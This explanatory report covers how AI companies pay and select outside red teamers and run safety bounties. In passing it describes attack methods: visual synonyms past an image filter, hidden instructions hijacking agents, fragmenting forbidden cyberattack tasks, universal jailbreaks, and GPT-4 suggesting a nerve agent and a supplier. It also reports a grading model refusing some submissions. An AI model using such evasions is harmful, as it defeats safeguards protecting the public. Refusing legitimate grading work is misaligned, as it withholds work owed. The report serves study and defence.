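# Paid external red teams for AI models: pay, independence, secrecy and who is chosen

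## What is a paid external red team, and why do AI companies use one?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can find and fix the flaws. An external red team is a person or firm outside the company that does this with the company's permission, usually for pay. One tester might spend a week trying to talk a chatbot into explaining how to culture a dangerous virus. Another might plant hidden instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows them and leaks its user's files. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both use external red teams before they release a major model. The company typically chooses the testers, pays them, decides what they may examine and reads the results first, so the terms of the engagement can influence which flaws people outside the company hear about.

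The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces its formal use to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. Computer security later adopted the term for hired attackers who imitate a real adversary and try to break into a particular network. The term has a looser meaning in AI. Participants in a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial testing and that it had no established best practices. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming lacks several things that red teaming in computer security has, including formal rules of engagement and settled channels for disclosing flaws. Programmers can often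 close an ordinary security hole with a small code change, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so an attack may still work a year after a tester reports it.

### Red teaming, assessment and expert probing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming from third-party assessment, though people often use "red teaming" for any test by an outsider. Under this distinction, red teaming stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies examples for later tests. In third-party assessment, an outside organisation measures what a model can do or reviews the company's evidence for a safety claim. For GPT-5, for example, the non-profit METR measured how long a task the model could complete on its own, and SecureBio tested its practical virology knowledge.

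Sometimes the assessor reviews the company's test instead of running its own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise the method. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

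Expert probing is a third activity. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that refuses nothing and let them try their own biological scenarios. The specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

An assessor produces a measurement whether the model does well or badly. But if a red teamer gets nothing past the safeguards, the result is a record of failed attempts, which may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the tester was weak. Paying for each flaw found therefore makes some sense for red teamers and very little for assessors, and OpenAI states that it never makes an assessor's payment depend on the findings.

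These boundaries are recent, and companies don't always follow them. A year before OpenAI drew them, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) described scientists judging how well the o1 models could draft biological experiment protocols, and counted this as red teaming. It now looks more like expert probing. When an older document says outsiders "red-teamed" a model, they may have attacked its safeguards, given an opinion about its abilities, or both.

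### Five ways of engaging an outsider

In the most familiar arrangement, the company recruits an individual expert and pays for their time. The tester hands back logged exchanges with the model, usually with a category, a risk rating and a note on how the tester arrived at it. Crowdworkers come through data-work platforms and deliver attacks in bulk. Such platforms supply Anthropic with people for adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.)

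Specialist firms sign a contract with the developer to attack a given model and return transcripts and a report. For a bounty or prize, the company or a contest organiser instead advertises a reward for a qualifying flaw, and whoever finds one submits it. Anthropic's public bounty for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The entrants found two jailbreaks that worked on one task each, but no universal jailbreak, which is a single reusable method that gets a model past its safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Evaluation organisations, such as METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular, receive early access from the developer and deliver a measurement or a written assessment. OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, and some decline.

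One organisation can fill several of these roles. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents, and it uses the entrants' work to test AI companies' models. It turned 1,810 attacks from the contests into a benchmark, which it ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also used techniques from the contests to train an automated attacker, which it ran against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

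### From DALL-E 2 to standing programmes

OpenAI first engaged outside experts in early 2022 to test the image generator DALL-E 2, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Those testers got around the filter against sexual images with "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before launch. Anthropic began by having crowdworkers attack an early model, and released all 38,961 of their attacks, while DeepMind began by using language models to attack its own model, Gopher. Anthropic later chose national security specialists to test Claude 2.

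Red teaming had entered public policy by 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned it eight times, by Feffer and colleagues' count. OpenAI had meanwhile begun matching its red teams to each product. It prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

The arrangements of 2026 are more permanent and more technical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four private red-teaming organisations that have worked with the company over several launches. They use both people and automated tools, and they have "grey-box" access, which lets them see part of how the system works. When the safeguards stop an attack, for example, the testers learn which stage stopped it, which ordinary users do not. A round-the-clock rapid-response team handles new findings, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)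 announced that the company is working with other companies to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

Outside firms tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in a similar way. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on cyberattack tasks and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts. Neither firm found a way to make the model build a working attack without help.

Outside testers do a modest share of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the model in-house. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated red teaming of Astra used 200,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips. As automated tools take over the search for variations on known attacks, the case for paying outside testers depends increasingly on their ability to find problems that the tools and the company's staff would miss.

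### What companies want from outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming. It can discover new risks. For example, testers who spoke with GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. It stress-tests safeguards, as with the visual synonyms. It brings in expertise that the company's staff lack, for example in medicine, law or a region's politics. It also provides independent assessment, which is meant to strengthen trust in the results by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

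A company could in principle achieve the first three by hiring the right employees. The fourth depends on the tester's independence, which is weaker when the company selects, instructs and pays the tester. Outside testing nonetheless has wide support. In a survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before they deploy powerful models. Feffer and colleagues are more sceptical. They accept that red teaming can find real faults, but argue that companies and officials who present it as the answer to every worry about AI come close to "security theater". Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, partly agree, conceding that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and some way of holding the company to account for the risks testers find.

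### From search to publication

Before the public can learn of a flaw through a red team, someone has to look in the right place, find the flaw, recognise it as a flaw and report it. The company then has to accept the report, and someone has to be free to publish it. If each of these six steps let through 80% of flaws (an invented figure), only about a quarter would become public, since 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. A bigger reward works mainly on the early steps, so it does little good if most flaws are lost later.

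Where testers look depends first on scope, the rules about which models, behaviours and methods they may examine and which findings count. The company's own staff usually set the initial priorities, because they see the model first, and the outsiders then narrow or widen them. CSET points out that these choices reflect the company's predictions about what harm its model might do, so nobody may be assigned to test for a harm that nobody predicted. Where testers look also depends on who they are, since people tend to search areas they know, and on how the company buys their time. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and harder areas may have gone untested.

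Finding a flaw takes skill, access and time, and companies pay testers mainly to attract skill and get more of their time. Testers must also recognize a flaw when they see it. A tester with no training in virology may not notice that an answer about cell cultures is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because the more a model knows, the more a person must know to judge its output. The mix of testers probably matters most for recognizing flaws.

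At the fourth step, the form of payment matters again. An expert on an hourly rate loses nothing by writing up a marginal oddity, whereas a bounty hunter has little reason to document something the rules exclude. Dependence, the tester's reliance on the company for income, access or future work, also matters. OpenAI values its long relationships with red-teaming firms because the testers come to know its policies and refine their attacks, but these relationships also give each firm something to lose. Early access to a model can be another tie, because, as Ahmad and colleagues warn, it can give testers an advantage in their own research or business. Most of the evidence on whether such ties soften what testers report comes from auditors in other fields.

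The company decides which findings to accept through triage, which means sorting reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope, serious or minor. These decisions can matter a lot, as Anthropic's review of the Trajectory Labs work shows. The firm reported 11 "candidate breaks". Anthropic judged that one consisted of finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Anthropic's policy allowed those pieces too. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone.

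That reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But real attackers can also divide their work into innocent-looking parts, and OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes "fragmented workflows" that become harmful in combination. Two companies could therefore count the same transcript differently. OpenAI reports that its four firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how much it damages the model's performance. It does not say how many attacks the firms submitted that fell short of those criteria.

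A company can fix a flaw as soon as it accepts the report, and the public may never hear of it. Non-disclosure agreements limit what is published, because they forbid testers to reveal what the company treats as confidential. OpenAI has its assessors sign them, and it reviews and approves what they publish, for accuracy as well as confidentiality. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. Companies have good reason to be cautious, since a published jailbreak with no known fix helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. But the secrecy leaves little on the public record. Of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three led to the release of any specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to the release of the full set of attacks.

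## What are hired testers paid, and what does paying for time reward?

AI companies seldom publish what they pay outside testers, so most of the known figures come from testers, recruiters' advertisements and academic studies. The best-known figure concerns GPT-4, which about 50 outside academics and professionals tested over six months before its release in March 2023. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI’s red team*, a Financial Times article. The testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of the interviewees received about $100 an hour, or between $1,000 and $4,000 in all. If OpenAI paid all 50 at that rate, their fees totaled between $50,000 and $200,000.

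Later that year OpenAI set up a standing pool of experts called the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI (2023) promised to pay members for their time on projects but named no rate. The work could take as little as five to ten hours a year. At $100 an hour, a member would earn $1,000 for ten hours, so membership could only be a sideline.

### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Companies are increasingly moving red teaming to outside vendors, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by Microsoft researchers. Mercor, one such vendor, recruits professionals to train and test models for leading AI laboratories. In March 2026, its listing *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) offered red teamers $50 to $111 an hour. Another listing, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, also online in 2026, offered $70 to $84 to people with at least five years' experience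 in a field such as cybersecurity, journalism or the life sciences. In August, Mercor offered $48 to $62 for a safety expert who spoke English and Swedish, according to its *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026). Mercor tells applicants that pay depends on the expertise needed and the sensitivity of the material.

Most of these rates are below the $100 that GPT-4's testers reported three years earlier. That doesn't prove that pay for the same work has fallen, because many of the GPT-4 testers were academics with narrow specialisms.

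Specialist firms pay their testers similar amounts. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that attacked Anthropic's Fable 5.1, advertised in November 2025 for a red teamer at $50 to $80 an hour on a full-time, two-month contract. At those rates, the roughly 74 hours the firm spent on Fable's cyberattack tasks would have cost it $3,700 to $5,920 in wages. Anthropic presumably paid more, since a firm also has to cover management, tools and profit. As a rough comparison from ordinary security testing, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) cites an average wage of about $53 an hour for penetration testers, who break into computer networks at the owner's request, while their firms typically charge clients $100 to $300 an hour.

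Academic studies show a wider spread. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises carried out by people. The lowest payment it reports is $38, for a session of less than an hour in which participants in Korea tried to make chatbots repeat stereotypes they had encountered in their own lives. The highest is $2,000, paid to cybersecurity professionals for ten hours. They were competing against an AI agent to attack computer systems, so $200 an hour may not be the going rate for attacking a model.

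In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid experts, and that none published the full cost of an exercise. Some researchers now report experts' fees, and recruiters advertise what they pay. But the 2026 review lists 12 exercises that offered money and two that offered some other reward, with no incentive listed for the rest. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) gives the size of the bonuses for 127 remote workers but not their base pay. Feffer and colleagues argued that publishing costs carries little risk and would help organisers decide where to spend their money. Without these figures, outside groups also can't tell whether they could afford to do this kind of testing themselves.

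### What an hourly fee buys

A tester on an hourly fee earns the same for a week of failed attacks as for a week that turns up a universal jailbreak. Suppose a tester has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of finding one in 40 hours. At $100 an hour, they earn $4,000 either way. A bounty would have to be $200,000 to give the same average return, and the tester would still earn nothing 49 times out of 50. Anyone who needs a predictable income is therefore more likely to search an unpromising area for a fee than for a prize.

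A lot of useful testing is dull. Roya Pakzad, one of the GPT-4 testers, tried the model in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names and numbers in Farsi. That comparison takes many ordinary prompts, and no single answer would look like a flaw worth a prize. Paid time also covers retesting, which a company needs in order to know whether its fixes hold. A bounty hunter has little reason to repeat an attack that has stopped working. The GPT-4 testers spread their hours over several months, and the security specialists among them told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer during that time.

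The drawback of an hourly fee is that it pays nothing extra for a hard find. Once a tester has enough material for a respectable report, ten more hours on a difficult attack pay the same as ten hours on variations of an easy one. Professional pride or the hope of more work may push testers towards the difficult attack. Mercor warns its contractors that it may extend, shorten or end a project depending on its needs and their performance. Such a contract rewards whatever the company treats as performance, so if a manager judges testers by the number of reports they write, they will probably write more.

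A cap on hours further encourages testers to look for simple flaws instead of serious ones. Suppose a tester has a ten-hour contract and needs two hours to learn how the model behaves. Each simple flaw takes an hour to find and write up, while a serious one takes 20 hours of building and discarding attacks. The tester can hand in eight simple flaws or an unfinished attempt at the serious one. Most would choose the eight, and the company might conclude that the model has only simple flaws. With 40 hours, the same tester could find the serious flaw and have 18 hours left for simple ones.

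Real exercises are consistent with this reasoning but don't prove it. The crowdworkers who kept returning to easy topics had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while the experts in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review had looser limits and explored risks in more detail. But the experts also knew more, and some had access to models without safeguards, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from time. No exercise in that review gave a crowd more time and more open-ended instructions, which would have helped separate these explanations.

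A short engagement can also produce a serious finding. Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the GPT-4 team, used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a nerve agent. White then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found somewhere to have the compound made. White already knew the chemistry, so learning it must have taken little of the paid time. A cap on paid time probably does the most damage when testers have to learn the subject or invent a new method of attack.

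Some recruiters now allow for slower work. Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist*, also online in 2026, described a job of about 35 hours a week at $60 to $90 an hour, with tasks that each take one or two days of continuous effort. Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026) instead offered cybersecurity experts $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task. A fixed price removes the temptation to stretch out the hours, but it rewards finishing quickly and pays nothing for further investigation once the task is complete.

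Instructions can correct for some of this. The organisers of the $2,000 exercise asked their professionals to put severe vulnerabilities first, move on if they couldn't find any, and write down lesser ones along the way.

OpenAI tried to reward attacks that were hard to find directly, by adding a bonus to base pay. In the exercise that *IH-Challenge* describes, each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task, trying to make the model break instructions that should have taken priority over the worker's own. For each combination, OpenAI put $30 per assigned worker into a pot, which the successful workers shared. With the usual 17 workers, the pot held $510, so each worker would get $30 if all of them succeeded, but a single successful worker would get the full $510.

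The workers averaged 33 attempts per task against the ordinary model and 52 against a version that OpenAI had trained to resist such attacks, while their success rate fell from 36% to 12%. The researchers took the extra attempts as a sign of greater effort, which the bonus may well have encouraged. But attempts would rise on a harder target even if nobody tried harder, because people presumably stop once they succeed, and fewer succeed early. When OpenAI added a monitor that checked the model's answers, the success rate fell to 7%, but average attempts also fell, to 43. The paper reports no comparison group on base pay alone, so the effect of the bonus is unknown.

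### The Sora protest

Some testers receive no money. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies sometimes offer outside experts free use of a model, job prospects or bragging rights instead. One such arrangement, for testing OpenAI's video generator Sora, broke down in November 2024.

OpenAI offered about 300 artists free access to Sora before its public release. On 26 November some of them put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could use Sora to make videos. In an open letter on the same page, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was really using them for publicity. They complained that hundreds of artists were testing for bugs and giving feedback, unpaid, for a company worth $150 billion. A select few would have their films screened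 through a competition, which the artists called minimal compensation. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They weren't against AI art, and they recommended that other artists use open-source video generators.

The protesters' page sent requests to OpenAI's servers with fixed login details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Because the protesters had no copy of the model, OpenAI could cut the page off, and it did so after about three hours by suspending access for all the early testers. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reports that visitors had made 217 videos by then, and that the protesters knowingly gave up their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme.

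OpenAI rejected the accusations. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) quoted a spokesperson who called participation "voluntary, with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The spokesperson said hundreds of artists had helped OpenAI prioritise features and safeguards, and that the company would continue to support them through grants and events. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said it only required artists to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details. Those requirements don't include the approval of videos, so the two sides seem to disagree about the rules.

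The artists said that their work was valuable and that OpenAI should pay for it. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, but the artists hadn't said that it forced them to work. OpenAI's own statement supports their claim that the work was valuable.

The protest shows that unpaid testers can come to resent a company's control over what they publish, and that some will give up their access to object to it. A contractor who depended on the company for income would have had more to lose. But the letter lists only 17 artists and collectives by name, along with some anonymous testers, and C21Media's *Sora testers leak text to video platform in protest* noted that nobody knew how many of the 300 supported the leak. It is also unclear whether a fee would have satisfied the protesters while the approval rule remained.

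The case is even weaker evidence about which flaws unpaid testers find. The artists did not accuse OpenAI of ignoring or hiding a safety problem, and many of them had joined to make art. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reported a claim that OpenAI forced testers to share only positive feedback. The artists' letter objects to the approval rule and describes the programme as more about advertising than criticism, but it doesn't claim that testers could share only positive feedback.

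### Insecure contracts and disturbing material

A good hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. Mercor hires many of its red teamers as independent contractors, and its *AI Red-Teamer* says that its standing advertisements stay open whether or not it has a suitable project that week. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* notes that independent contractors in California don't have employees' right to the minimum wage, overtime pay or rest breaks. Clarkson has an interest in the matter because it is suing the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI on behalf of their contractors. By contrast, Mercor's 35-hour-a-week post comes with employment and benefits through a staffing company.

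AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, and its competitors cut workers' pay for overtime. The report is based on more than 50 interviews with the companies' contractors. Nearly all of the interviewees wrote prompts or rated answers to train models, so their experience is only indirect evidence about red teamers.

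The work can also be upsetting. Someone testing for hate speech or child abuse has to imagine what a malicious user would want, ask the model for it, and then read or watch the result. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this differs from moderating social media because red teamers help create the disturbing material as well as view it. The paper cites reports of nightmares, intrusive thoughts and lasting guilt among testers, and an experiment in which people gave pretend electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the character wasn't real. They still reacted, though less strongly, when they could communicate with it only by text.

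Anthropic's early crowdworkers, by contrast, felt positively about their tasks, according to Pendse and colleagues. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on how red teaming affects people. They also warn against assuming that testers are fine because none of them seek help. After a public red-teaming event at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, the organisers took the event to be safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, but stigma or lack of awareness could have kept people away.

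Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*, reported that contract workers filed a class action against Scale AI, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem on 17 January 2025. The workers allege that the firms did not properly warn them how disturbing the material would be. They claim injuries including depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content*. The allegations concern model training in general, not red teaming specifically.

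*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides some direct evidence that distress drives testers away. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One engineer described a team that checked AI-generated pornography. Men who said the work disturbed them left or moved to other tasks, including a senior colleague who said the images had affected his sex life. Managers replaced the men with women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, and one red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns. However, only two interviewees worked for independent red-teaming companies, and an account of one team can't show how often hired outsiders leave.

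Neither Ren and colleagues nor Pendse and colleagues measured whether distress or insecure work lowers the quality of testing, but it seems likely. When experienced testers leave, the interns who replace them have to learn from scratch how a model tends to fail. Organisers often protect testers by letting them skip topics that upset them. This is humane, but it may leave only a handful of people to test the most disturbing subjects. Extra pay for sensitive material may persuade more people to take on those subjects, but it doesn't make the material less harmful to them.

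## How do AI safety bounties work, and which flaws do they leave out?

A bounty can pay extra for the difficult attacks that an hourly fee doesn't reward, but testers who find nothing earn nothing. Testers therefore use the bounty's rules to judge which discoveries are worth their time.

Software companies have long paid bounties for security holes, but they were slower to pay for reports of unsafe behaviour by AI models. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report model safety problems on a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, though Anthropic said it had already been rewarding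 invited researchers for such flaws. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, compared seven companies and found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI began paying for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required entrants to find one prompt that would make the model answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, starting from a fresh chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms a few weeks later and added that the prompt must not set off the company's moderation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex, the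 company's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the series a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward.

| Round opened | Model | Questions | Reward for one universal jailbreak | Reward for answering every question with several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 to the first finder | $10,000 to the first team |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 to the first finder | $10,000 to the first team |
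| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000 to the first finder | None listed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 | None listed |

Every round also offered smaller awards for partial success, at OpenAI's discretion. People apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI also invites testers from a list it has vetted. Everyone who is accepted signs a non-disclosure agreement.

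The bounty narrowed when the $10,000 prize disappeared. Since April 2026, any reward for a set of prompts that together answer every question has been at OpenAI's discretion. Such a set is still a serious finding, because someone who wanted to build a weapon could use five prompts almost as easily as one. The GPT-5.5 terms also describe the questions as being about biology alone, so a jailbreak that worked only for chemical weapons would probably not qualify.

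It isn't clear whether OpenAI still pays only the first finder. Its July 2026 announcement offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and leaves out the word "first", which could mean that every finder gets paid, but OpenAI didn't say that it had dropped the rule. This matters in a permanent programme because, if OpenAI pays only once for each model, other testers have little reason to continue after someone wins, and the company may learn of only one of several flaws. The announcement also gives no results from the earlier rounds, including whether anyone won.

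### What a prize is worth to an entrant

Suppose 50 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, and there is a 30% chance that one of them wins (the 50 and the 30% are invented). On average the company pays out 0.3 × $25,000 = $7,500, so each entrant can expect $7,500 ÷ 50 = $150. If each spends 40 hours trying, that comes to $3.75 an hour. Raising the prize to $50,000 doubles this to $7.50, if the larger prize doesn't attract more competitors.

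A GPT-4 tester could earn $4,000 in 40 hours. To expect the same amount from the $25,000 prize, an entrant would need a 16% chance of winning it. Few people could reasonably believe their chance was that high, because it is more than half of the whole group's chance.

Some people still have good reasons to enter. Entrants differ in skill, and one with a 10% chance of winning can expect $2,500, or $62.50 an hour. Someone who already has a promising method from earlier work might need only two hours to try it, and even an average chance is then worth $75 an hour. Others have a salary and enter as a hobby or as part of their research. A win can also lead to paid work. Gray Swan, for example, invites top performers in its contests to join its commercial testing, according to Jeremy Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

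The same arithmetic explains why partial results may go unreported. If a tester has a prompt that answers four of the five questions and thinks there is a 20% chance of getting the fifth, keeping quiet and carrying on is worth about $5,000 on average with a $25,000 prize. Reporting the prompt now would bring an award of unknown size, and OpenAI might then fix the weakness the tester was relying on, so most people would wait. If they never get the fifth answer, they may decide that a small, uncertain award isn't worth a write-up.

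A company can reduce this problem by publishing a fixed price for each partial result, so that testers know what an early report is worth, or by recording progress automatically, as Anthropic did in a public contest in 2025.

### Anthropic's bounties

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards that the company hadn't yet released. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms, managed the programme, and Anthropic chose the entrants from applicants with relevant experience. The safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden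 questions. Nobody got all ten with a single jailbreak, so nobody earned the reward for a universal one.

Those safeguards also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic built a more practical version and let anyone attack it for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 entrants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

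No one succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods weren't general enough. Only two entrants were entitled to a prize, but Anthropic paid all four, which raised the total from the promised $30,000 to $55,000.

That works out at about $15 for each hour entrants spent, although 335 of the 339 received nothing. This is more than in the invented example, partly because Anthropic chose to be generous. A company can use its discretion in testers' favour, as Anthropic did, but testers can't plan around generosity they learn of only afterwards.

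The contest software took entrants through the questions in order, so Anthropic could see how far each one had got. It later regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. If the rules had relied on testers to report success, there might have been no record of those two people's progress. But a log of attempts doesn't show why a tester thought an approach was promising, which could be the most useful part of a partial result.

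In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for jailbreaks that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a short round, again open only to selected entrants, that closed on 18 May. The entrants then moved to a continuing programme on Claude Opus 4. By June 2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

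Anyone can enter Anthropic's separate security bounty, but it doesn't pay for unsafe answers. The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Researchers can email these findings to the company, but the rules list no reward for them.

### Public programmes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty, which is open to the public, on 25 March 2026. It pays mainly for failures of AI agents, such as obeying hidden instructions on a web page. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Other harmful actions by an agent also qualify if the tester can show "plausible and material harm". The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around its bans on abusive accounts.

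OpenAI decides the size of each reward, up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top reward goes to testers who find a severe problem, can reproduce it consistently and recommend a clear fix.

This programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI sends people who want to look for them to its private campaigns, which cover particular kinds of harm, such as biological weapons. So a tester who isn't accepted into one can't count on payment from OpenAI for a jailbreak, however dangerous. OpenAI may make an exception for an unlisted flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

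Google's rules are similar. According to the forum post, Google pays up to $20,000, depending on the type of flaw and the importance of the product. The highest rewards are for flaws that cause AI systems to take harmful actions without permission or leak private data. Google also pays for flaws that let an attacker steal a model, manipulate another user's AI system, or carry out some kinds of phishing. It doesn't pay for hallucinations or for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

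Some of the excluded flaws have serious consequences. Kevin Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (July 2026) that a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. Independent bounties fill part of the gap. For example, 0DIN explains in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it pays researchers for jailbreaks according to their severity and impact.

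### Prize contests

A contest organiser announces the prize money and the contest dates. Gray Swan's largest contest opened in October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. It used simulated environments so that successful attacks would do no real damage. A person had to supervise every agent, and the rules barred anyone who ignored an agent that misbehaved.

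Gray Swan's public contests are open to people with no record in security. Kahn reported that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Beginners can practise on easier challenges between contests and earn certificates. About 15,000 people have joined the platform's online community, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the number able and willing to attack the best models has fallen because the work has become more technical. If a tenth of the community entered the October contest, the prize money would average $200 per entrant, so most entrants presumably had other reasons to take part too.

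A contest organiser can set aside money for the best attempts even if nobody achieves a complete break, so partial results are worth submitting. But a contest covers only the scenarios its organiser builds. An entrant in Gray Swan's October contest who noticed that an agent gave worse advice to women than to men would have had no scenario to submit it under.

### Who decides what counts

In every company programme, the company makes the final decision on each report. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports to its public bounty and may transfer them between the two programmes. Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. The single payment removes the reason to split one discovery into several reports, but paying only the first reporter rewards speed over careful investigation.

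A fixed list of questions makes triage simpler, but Anthropic's 2025 contest still had grading mistakes and hard cases. Claude graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% on one question. Most entrants who got a refusal tried again. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result with a better grader. It was harder to decide whether a jailbreak was universal. Anthropic called one jailbreak borderline, partly because the entrant had given the model some of the answer.

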